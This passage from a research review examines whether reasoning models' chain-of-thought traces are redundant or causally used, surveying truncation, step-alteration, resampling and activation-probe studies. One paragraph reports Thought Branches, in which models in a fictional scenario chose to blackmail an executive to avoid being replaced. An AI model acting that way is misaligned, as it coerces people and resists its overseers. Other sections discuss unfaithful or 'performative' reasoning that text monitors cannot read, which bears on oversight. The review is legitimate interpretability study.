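| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median *k*\* was 1, so the first step was enough in at least half the traces. On a problem about the domain of log *x*², R1 wrote 86 steps, and the first already contained what it needed. In the rest, R1 derived the result again in other ways and considered which kind of logarithm the question meant. By contrast, R1 took 45 steps to convert a number between bases, and no cut before the last step gave the correct answer.

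Redundancy fell with difficulty in all four models. Between the easiest and hardest of MATH500's five levels, it dropped from 72% to 59% for R1, from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B, from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 94% to 83% for Qwen3. R1's average *k*\* rose from 1.6 steps to 19. Zhai and colleagues write that total trace length grew even faster, but in that case redundancy would have risen with difficulty.

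The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When the team tested whether the minimum step length mattered, they got about 76% for R1 on MATH500 at every length they tried, compared with 69% in their main results. They say the two results agree and don't explain the difference.

The outside judge's lower figures mean the model could often answer from text that was not yet enough for another reader. The gap was largest for Qwen3, at almost 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from its own style of writing. Qwen3 may also just be better at solving the problems. The judge's figures are an imperfect measure of what the text contains, because the judge was also given the question and could probably solve some of these problems unaided, even though it was instructed to rely only on the reasoning.

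### Deleting one step

Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from finished traces and checked whether the forced answer became wrong. The answer became wrong for only 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH500 (0.9%) and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K (4.1%). They conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable.

If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the step was unnecessary when the model wrote it. The rest of the finished trace still contains everything the model derived from that step. If the model calculates 47 × 30 = 1,410 in step 7 and uses that number in step 8, it can answer without step 7, but it might never have written step 8 without it. The end of a trace also usually reveals the answer. When the team kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's traces, the judge found the correct answer every time, so deleting one step from the middle of such a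 trace could hardly make a difference.

If two steps state the same essential result, the model can do without one of them, but perhaps not without both.

### Keeping a fixed share of the trace

Other researchers cut every trace at the same fraction of its length. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500. Among the problems the model had solved with its full trace, it still solved

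- more than 90% with the first three-quarters of the trace
- about three-quarters with the first half
- nearly half with the first quarter.

So half the trace was not enough for about one in four of the problems. This suggests less redundancy than the redundancy ratio does, partly because a fixed cut gives the model only one chance to be right, while the ratio uses the first success among many cuts.

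Han and colleagues also found that cutting the trace corrected some wrong answers, and that cutting it shorter corrected more of them. They take this as evidence that too much reasoning misleads the model. But as with Feng and colleagues' edited traces, some of the gain may come from giving the model another chance to answer.

### Whether the answer was already in the text

When a model is made to answer from a partial trace and gets it right, it may have worked out the result without writing it, or it may only be copying a result already in the text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, separated these cases by searching each partial trace for the correct answer. They cut traces from three distilled R1 models on grade-school and AIME problems in 11 languages.

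On the grade-school problems, most of the early gains in accuracy came before the correct answer had appeared in the text. The researchers call this latent reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model, working in English, averaged 75% accuracy across all the cuts on these problems and 18% on AIME. When it was right early on AIME, it had usually written the answer already. These models could often work out the answer before writing it on easy problems, but rarely on hard ones.

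The search checks only for the final answer, so it misses intermediate results already in the text. If a trace for 47 × 36 is cut after "47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282", the answer 1,692 has not appeared, but a model forced to answer there needs only one more addition. It would be doing that addition without writing it out and relying on the text for the rest.

Nemotron-32B, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning, behaved differently from the distilled models. Its accuracy on English grade-school problems averaged 88% across all the cuts, but in about four-fifths of the correct cases the answer was already in the text before the cut. The model often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then went on reflecting. A redundancy ratio would be high for both Nemotron and the distilled models. But Nemotron may well have needed to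 write out its early steps to compute the answer, and the possible padding is the text that followed.

### When the model can answer without a trace

If a model can solve a problem without a trace, its first forced answer will be correct whatever the first step contains. Zhai and colleagues made their first cut after step 1, so they can't tell how often this happened. The median *k*\* was 1, so this could account for many of their results.

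Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) included a cut before the first step in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. Averaged over six models, accuracy with no trace was 69% on MATH500 and 13% on AIME, compared with 95% and 67% with full traces. A high redundancy ratio on MATH500 may therefore mostly reflect how easy the problems are for the model. If so, the ratio is weak evidence of what traces do on problems where the model needs them.

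How often the answer changes during a trace also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, forcing an answer before the first sentence of the trace and after each sentence. The forced answer never changed in 50–68% of traces on multiple-choice questions, compared with 8–31% on mathematics. The paper's headline result, that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on 32% of questions, is an average over several tasks, including one where the model chooses a software tool and almost never changes its answer. On mathematics, the same model's answer changed in about 80% of traces.

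A model could also answer without a trace because it has memorised the solution. Liu, Zhao and colleagues took grade-school problems that their models had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each so that the answer should change. On about 30% of the edited problems in English, at least one of ten new attempts still gave the old answer. That figure may overstate memorisation, since about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the models still solved 70–86% of them. Memorisation seems to explain some of the early answers but not most.

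### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model whose trace is cut short may keep reasoning in its answer. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer, and their prompt for mathematics asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under these conditions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 82% of MATH500 with no trace. When Han and colleagues prompted the same model to state its final answer straight away, it kept fewer than half of its correct answers, even with the first quarter of the trace.

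A model is unlikely to do that much better with no trace than with a quarter of one. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the model probably worked the problems out in its answer. It had room to do so, since Han and colleagues' full responses averaged only 2,391 tokens. Guan and colleagues' figures may therefore measure how much text the model can move from the trace to the answer, rather than how much it can do without.

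Zhai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by limiting forced answers to 64 tokens and supplying the opening of the answer box, so the model could do little except fill it in.

A strict limit has a drawback too, because models rarely see interrupted reasoning during training. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B to give the same answer from a randomly cut trace as from the full one. When stopped after 256 tokens on GSM8K, the model scored 86%, up from 55% before this training. Its score with 8,192 tokens hardly changed. The original model probably scored lower at 256 tokens partly because it was not used to being cut off, in which case the test made the later text look more necessary than it was. But the training also shortened the model's traces, so it may have learned to do more of the useful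 reasoning in the first 256 tokens.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) raises the similar concern that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question.

### Early luck

Measuring redundancy from the first correct forced answer overstates it, because that answer may be a lucky guess. Suppose a model works out the answer at step 15 of 20, and each forced answer before then has an independent 20% chance of being right. The first correct one comes at step 4.8 on average, so the redundancy ratio averages 76%, when the 15 steps the model needed would give a ratio of 25%. In a real trace, forced answers at neighbouring cuts tend to agree, so the bias is probably smaller.

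Guan and colleagues' data show the bias. They forced 16 answers at every cut and looked for the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut. When they used only four of the 16 answers at each cut, the figure rose to 74.7% for the same traces. Even 16 answers may be too few to remove the bias.

Forced answers can also change and then change back within three sentences. In Datta and colleagues' mathematics traces, this happened three to six times per trace, depending on the model. An early correct answer may therefore be temporary.

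Counting only correct traces adds a further bias, because it leaves out traces in which the model had the right answer early and then switched to a wrong one. The later text in those traces did affect the answer, though for the worse.

Lorup (2026) used a stricter definition in *Concise-9B*. He forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and treated the answer as settled only once that forced answer and all later ones matched the final one. In the 20-step example, if the forced answers after steps 6, 7 and 8 were wrong and all those from step 9 on were right, the answer would settle at step 9, and the redundant share would be 55% instead of 80%.

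Lorup applied this to all of Qwen3.5-9B's traces, including the wrong ones. The share of thinking tokens that came after the answer had settled was 54% on 1,276 hard problems and 64% on 2,275 more varied ones. For traces that ended with a wrong answer, it was 59% on both sets, so the model often kept going without correcting its mistake.

The four studies that measured when the answer arrives controlled for different things:

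| | Traces counted | Tested with no trace | Room to reason in the answer | When the answer counts as reached | Share of the trace after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Correct only | No | 64 tokens | First correct forced answer | 61–93% |
| Guan and colleagues | All | Yes | 4,096 tokens | Earliest cut with the highest accuracy | 41–74% |
| Datta and colleagues, mathematics | All | Yes | None | After the last change | 25–51% |
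| Lorup | All | No | About 48 tokens | When all later forced answers match the final one | 54–64% |

Datta and colleagues' percentages appear to exclude traces where the answer never changed, and including them would raise the range. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports 41–52% for five models, counting from the first forced answer that matches the final one.

Lorup's result is good evidence that much of a long trace leaves the answer unchanged, because early luck and reasoning in the answer can't easily explain it. This would be hard to see by reading the traces, since the text could still read like an unfinished derivation for thousands of tokens before the model began to state its final answer consistently. Lorup also searched the traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is", and only 5–11% of the tokens came after that point.

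### One trace and the habit behind it

Text that doesn't change the answer in one trace may still be part of a strategy that improves accuracy across many. Suppose a model solves 20 problems in 20 steps each, reaching an answer at step 6 and spending the other 14 steps checking it. In 19 traces the answer is already right, so the check doesn't change it. In the other trace the answer is wrong, and the check corrects it at the last step.

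The redundancy ratio is 70% in 19 of the traces and zero in the other, an average of 66.5%. But if the model stopped checking, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 95%, even though the checks had no effect on 19 of the 20 answers. The benefit of checking would be smaller if the checks also overturned some correct answers.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning would strengthen this habit, because responses with checks receive more reward on average. We would therefore expect a high redundancy ratio from a model that has learned to check its work usefully, but we would also expect one from a model whose checks never find anything.

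The ratio depends on hindsight, because only the whole trace shows where the answer settled. While the model is still reasoning, its current answer may yet change. Lorup found that stopping every trace where its answer settled would have cut Qwen3.5-9B's token use to 44% on the hard problems without changing any answers. He then tried a rule that needs no hindsight, stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed. On the hard problems, this used about as many tokens as stopping with hindsight, but accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. On the more varied problems, it fell by 2.4 points.

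A cruder rule, tested by Zhai and colleagues, did much worse. It stopped R1's traces on MATH500 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often repeats an intermediate result before using it. Datta and colleagues had more success with a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the current answer will be the final one. It saved about 500 tokens per question for Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

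Guan and colleagues could match the accuracy of full traces with only 14% of the thinking tokens by choosing in hindsight where to stop each trace. Choosing the best stopping points could raise accuracy from 72% to 81%. But they chose those points by checking which forced answers were correct, so part of the improvement is luck that no real stopping rule could reproduce.

Testing whether the habit is useful requires comparing a model that has it with one that has less of it. Lorup did this by training Qwen3.5-9B to be more concise. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four responses to every problem, and he fine-tuned it mainly on the two shortest correct ones. On 8,983 new problems with a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, the resulting model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, against 82.2% for the original. On the two sets where he had forced answers, 86% of the thinking tokens it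 saved came from after the answer had settled. At this limit, then, the model could lose the habit of writing about a third of its text with almost no loss of accuracy.

The result changed somewhat when Lorup let the traces that had hit the limit continue to 80,000 tokens. The concise model then solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Fifteen of that gap of 25 came from the 279 competition mathematics problems, where the original model's longest traces were still reaching correct answers.

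## What happens when steps are altered, removed or replaced

Cutting a trace short shows when a model can give its answer, but not whether it used the written steps. If a model asked for 47 × 36 is stopped after "47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282" and answers 1,692, it might not have used those two numbers. Changing 1410 to 1420 helps test this, because a model that uses the written number should answer 1,702.

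In tests like this, altering a single step often has little effect on the answer, but a few sentences matter a great deal. The other steps aren't necessarily padding, because models can repair errors and find the same result elsewhere in the trace.

Researchers change traces in four main ways:

- They alter the numbers in a step, to see whether the answer depends on them.
- They delete a step, to see whether the model can manage with the rest.
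- They paraphrase a step, to see whether its exact wording matters.
- They resample, which means discarding a step and everything after it and letting the model write a new continuation.

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into single steps in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

### Continuing from a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a larger version of that experiment. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted the steps after it, and had the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was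 correct.

| Test | Normal accuracy | Recovered without comment | Corrected the error openly | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

A language model sorted the continuations, and the split between the two kinds of recovery depended heavily on the instructions it was given. The last column did not depend heavily on them, because it includes only continuations with a wrong final answer.

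The harder the task was for the model, the more often it followed the error. GSM8K also had a different kind of alteration, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations to separate the two effects. Misleading text led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and changed numbers did in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multistep arithmetic. They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. Their figures suggest that the kind matters more than this on hard arithmetic, because misleading text succeeded in only 19–24% of cases on BBH's three computational tasks, which include multistep arithmetic.

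Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but recovering from an altered step doesn't prove that. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can check the altered number against it and recalculate, which it can't do without reading the step.

Training models to reason at length probably makes such repairs more common. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generally followed errors less often than Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, although the model learned by imitating R1's traces. Either way, a model that has learned to check its work may rely on a correct step and still recover when an experimenter corrupts it.

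### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a score for how much each sentence of a trace affects the answer. They published the first version in October 2025 and have since extended it to models from 2026. The True-Thinking Score combines two effects, both based on forced answers:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps, step) − P(answer | earlier steps, altered step)

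sufficiency = P(answer | altered earlier steps, step) − P(answer | altered earlier steps, altered step)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Here "answer" means the one the model gives after its full trace, and P is the probability the model assigns to that answer when forced to answer right after the step. To alter a step, the researchers add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. They delete the step if it has no numbers, but in earlier steps they change only numbers.

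Suppose a trace for 47 × 36 has already reached 1,692, and the next step checks the result with "50 × 36 = 1800, minus 3 × 36 = 108, gives 1692." With the earlier steps intact, the probability of 1,692 is 0.97 after this check and 0.95 after an altered version, so necessity is 0.02. With the earlier numbers altered, the probability is 0.40 after the original check and 0.10 after the altered one, so sufficiency is 0.30. The score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16.

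The model barely needs the check when the earlier steps are sound (0.02), but the check can help it recover the answer when they are not (0.30). Testing only for necessity would have made the check look almost useless. The formula uses the absolute value of each effect because a step that pulls the model away from its answer still influences the model.

### Decorative steps in large models

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models and count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

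Decorative steps can look like careful work. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano-30B simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result by working through it again. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. Most low-scoring steps are calculations, but calculations are common in mathematical traces, so they may not be more likely to be decorative than other steps.

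The team then removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and had the model answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. Later steps tend to score higher, so the remaining half probably still contained the answer in many traces. The single-step deletions by Zhai and colleagues had the same problem.

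Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces with half the steps removed. They report that this cut its reasoning length by 66%, but their table shows a drop of a third on MATH, from 732 tokens to 488. They probably reported the share of tokens that remained, about two-thirds, as the reduction. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%, and the model used a fifth fewer tokens.

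### Making a model use or ignore a step

To test whether decorative steps differ inside the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations at the ends of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. The difference is a direction that they can add to or subtract from the activations at any step, a technique called steering.

They tested the direction on competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered correctly despite an altered step. Adding the direction at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. The model apparently began to use a step it would otherwise have disregarded. Where an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, subtracting the direction restored the correct answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction.

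The second effect is less convincing in other models. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, subtracting the direction restored 54% of answers, while subtracting a random direction restored 48%. Disturbing the altered step in almost any way may be enough to weaken its influence.

A further experiment used cases in which models had followed wrong earlier steps and ignored a correct check. Steering the models' activations at the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. So a model can ignore a check that contains the information it needs, and steering can make it use that check.

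These results come from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are smaller than the models that produced the headline percentages. It is also unclear what the direction represents. It may partly separate statements of the final answer from other text. A step can score 0.9 only if both effects are at least 0.8, and steps that state the final answer are likely candidates because altering one changes the number the model is about to repeat.

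### Why a low score need not mean padding

The score can miss a calculation that matters only later, because the model must answer immediately after the step. Suppose step 20 of a 30-step solution uses a value from step 5. At step 5 the model can't solve the problem yet, so the probability of the right answer might be 0.004 after the correct value and 0.001 after an altered one, a difference of 0.003. If both effects are about that small, the score is about 0.003 and the step counts as decorative, even though the solution depends on it. This may also help explain why later steps score higher.

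A trace may also state the same result twice, so altering one copy leaves the other intact. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports null results from altering single steps and attributes them to this kind of redundancy. The sufficiency term is meant to catch such cases by altering the earlier copies too. But it makes up only half of the score, and it leaves the unaltered step in conflict with everything before it, so the model may not use that step.

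A similar problem arises when the model repairs the altered step. If an experimenter changes "47 × 30 = 1410" to "45 × 31 = 1412", the question still contains 47 × 36. A capable model can detect the mismatch and use the right numbers, so its answer stays the same.

A threshold higher than 0.005 would be just as defensible. When Zhao and colleagues computed the steering direction from steps scoring below 0.03 instead of from high-scoring steps, it had almost no effect, and they suggest that the model treats these steps as decorative too. With a threshold of 0.03, most of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's steps on AIME would probably count as decorative, because the average score is about 0.03 and a few very high scores pull it up.

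Altering a step's numbers leaves its token positions in place, and the model may still use those positions for computation, as it can with filler tokens. A decorative step may therefore support hidden computation instead of being padding.

### Resampling from a sentence

Resampling avoids forced answers by letting the model finish its reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The team chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, the team generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it. From the second group, they used only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of different meaning, and measured how much the final answers differed from those in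 the first group.

Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had larger effects than calculations and recalled facts. When the team used forced answers instead, calculations ranked as most important.

One example shows why resampling and forced answers disagree. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits of four bits each. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which later gave 419,430 and led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had chosen the right approach but had not yet carried it out.

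Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, applied a similar method to small Qwen3 models, with 50 continuations per step. They call a step consequential if they are confident that it changes the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were relatively rare, and rarer with thinking mode on than off. Responses to easy problems were less likely to contain one than responses to AIME problems.

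A step's wording gave little indication of whether it was consequential. In one geometry trace, the model twice wrote that there might be a mistake. A general doubt about the setup changed nothing, but a doubt about the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were better than a simple baseline at identifying consequential steps, but missed much of what resampling revealed.

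A reasoning trace may be necessary even if none of its steps is consequential. Suppose a model multiplies six-digit numbers step by step and gets 99% of them right. Its probability of success is about 0.99 before every step, so no step raises it much, yet the model might fail almost every time if it had to answer without writing out the steps. Resampling identifies the points where the reasoning could have gone another way, and routine computation has few of them.

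Du and colleagues found that 61% of responses were already likely to succeed at the first step with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They estimated each response's chance of success by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so the increase shows that the model can reliably solve more problems when it writes a trace. It doesn't establish their conclusion that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

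### Sentences that come back

After a sentence is removed, a model may also write the same idea again a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. They chose traces in which the model decided to blackmail the executive.

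Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

The team also compared sentences the model might have written at that point with sentences from elsewhere. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Similar sentences drawn from the model's own continuations had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Handwritten changes can therefore understate a trace's influence.

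It's unclear whether this applies to altered numbers in mathematical traces. On MATH, handwritten sentences substantially changed the model's next steps in 65% of cases, compared with 55% for resampled sentences, but the average local change was slightly larger for resampled sentences.

### Training on the wrong traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) altered the traces that models learned from, rather than a finished model's trace. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded each cell that A* added to its list of cells to explore or finished exploring. A program can check every entry in such a trace, which is impossible for R1's prose.

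The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write the correct trace before the path. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each trace swapped for one from a different maze. They also trained a model on loop-free mazes with no traces. The table gives the share of test mazes where each model found a valid path.

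| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free, same method | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Caves with open chambers | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves with open chambers | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

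The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as the others or better.

The team then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding the answer. On loop-free mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the one trained on swapped traces. The model trained on correct traces for random-wall mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on those mazes, but its traces followed the intended algorithm less faithfully, with validity falling from 81.1% to 43.4%.

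Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of traces does not come from what they mean to a reader. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because in a smaller experiment accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. The drop also suggests that content can matter, because if the model's answers had never depended on its traces, making some of them wrong should not have lowered accuracy.

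The benefit of swapped traces has two possible explanations. The model may use the trace's token positions for hidden computation about the real maze. Or it may learn how mazes work in general, such as which cells are adjacent, from predicting hundreds of thousands of search traces during training. In that case, the trace it writes at test time could be padding. Making the trained model answer without a trace would help distinguish between these explanations.

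There are good reasons to doubt that the result extends to large models trained with reinforcement learning. In the swapped data, a trace contained no information about its own maze, so relying on it could not help the model solve that maze. When a model generates its own traces and is rewarded for correct answers, a useful intermediate result can increase its reward. The maze models also practised one narrow task half a million times, while a large model has to solve many kinds of problem it has not practised. When experimenters alter steps in larger models' reasoning on hard problems, the answers often change.

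Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on the maze data and got results largely consistent with those from models trained from scratch, though they warn that Qwen's unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. Related work on question answering found that fine-tuning on incorrect traces could beat fine-tuning on correct ones. These experiments, too, trained models to imitate supplied traces, so they don't show what happens when a model develops its own.

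### Whether to call it reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, co-authored the maze study and has drawn a broader conclusion from it. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should call these traces "intermediate tokens" rather than "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that when a model writes "aha", the next forward pass differs only in having one more token in its input, whereas a person may say it because something has just changed in their mind.

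Kambhampati and colleagues also think the usual terms encourage misplaced trust. In an experiment by their group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. In another, R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable. The group suggests thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can follow it.

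Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that some passages may be interpretable, but argue that users can't rely on this. They also don't object to research on how the tokens help the model, and cite Bogdan and colleagues as an example. That research weakens the argument about "aha", because adding a single sentence to the context can change which answer the model reaches.

The dispute is mainly about whether the text gives a reader the logical steps to the answer. A trace can lack those steps without being padding, as Baherwani and colleagues found when Qwen3-235B learned to use "wait" as a private signal.

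## What a model's activations show while it reasons

On easy multiple-choice questions, a small classifier can often predict a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning trace points to any option. On harder questions, the classifier usually can't predict the answer until later, as the reasoning gets closer to it. In some long traces, therefore, the model deliberates over questions it could already answer. But the answer the classifier detects may be only a first guess, which the model can still change.

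### How a probe finds an answer

To train a probe, researchers have a model answer many questions and save its activations at each token. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the model's own final answer from those activations, and test it on new questions. If the probe can predict from the first tenth of a trace that the model will answer B, the activations already held information about that answer, even if the model was still comparing the options in its written reasoning.

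The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the activations at a single token position. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes barely beat chance on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, with an average accuracy of 32% against about 28%. Their attention probe reached 88%. It predicts the answer from a weighted average of the activations in the trace so far, and learns which positions are informative enough to get more weight. The team trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work at any length.

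A probe could in principle compute the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. To rule this out, the team trained a second probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. This is weak evidence, because a probe with nothing consistent to learn would score at chance anyway. Forced answers are a better check because they come from the model itself.

### Recall questions and science questions

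Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer:

- The attention probe used the activations.
- The forced answer was the letter the model gave when it had to reply at once.
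- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or abstained if the text showed no clear preference.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched their accuracy later. In one example, a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

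On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, at least for R1. To quantify the contrast, the team defined a performativity rate. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace, measured the slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace's length, and averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's rises from 20% to 95%. The average slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, so the rate is 0.60. If both rise from 30% to 70%, the rate is zero. The team also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

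| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was highly performative on recall questions but barely so on science questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on science questions was about half its rate on recall.

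The rate has two weaknesses. First, it measures how much the gap between probe and monitor changes, not how large the gap is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero even though the text lagged behind the activations. Second, the monitor could abstain, but the probe and the forced answer had to pick an option. Part of the early gap may therefore come from comparing a best guess with a stated preference.

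The probes were also weaker on science questions, because the team trained them only on MMLU-Redux. R1's probe averaged 68% on GPQA-Diamond, 20 points lower than on recall questions. The weaker probe could have missed early answers, but forcing R1 to answer, which requires no trained probe, gave almost the same rate.

### Larger models have readable answers sooner

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models distilled from R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. It was more accurate from the start in the larger models, but differed little between those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Early in the trace, the probe read answers best in the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

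Larger models remember more facts, so they need less reasoning to answer a recall question. The same question can therefore lead to useful reasoning in a small model and performative reasoning in a large one. The gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the trace was smaller in the smaller models, which fits this explanation. However, the models differ in training as well as size, because the distilled models learned to imitate R1's traces, while R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Probes on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed altogether, perhaps because the probes' training was unstable.

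### Stopping when the probe is confident

Running a probe while the model is writing takes little compute, so the probe's confidence can be used to decide when to stop a trace. R1's probe was well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping each trace once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer.

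Their headline figures are savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for R1, however, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a score of 80% would drop to about 78%.

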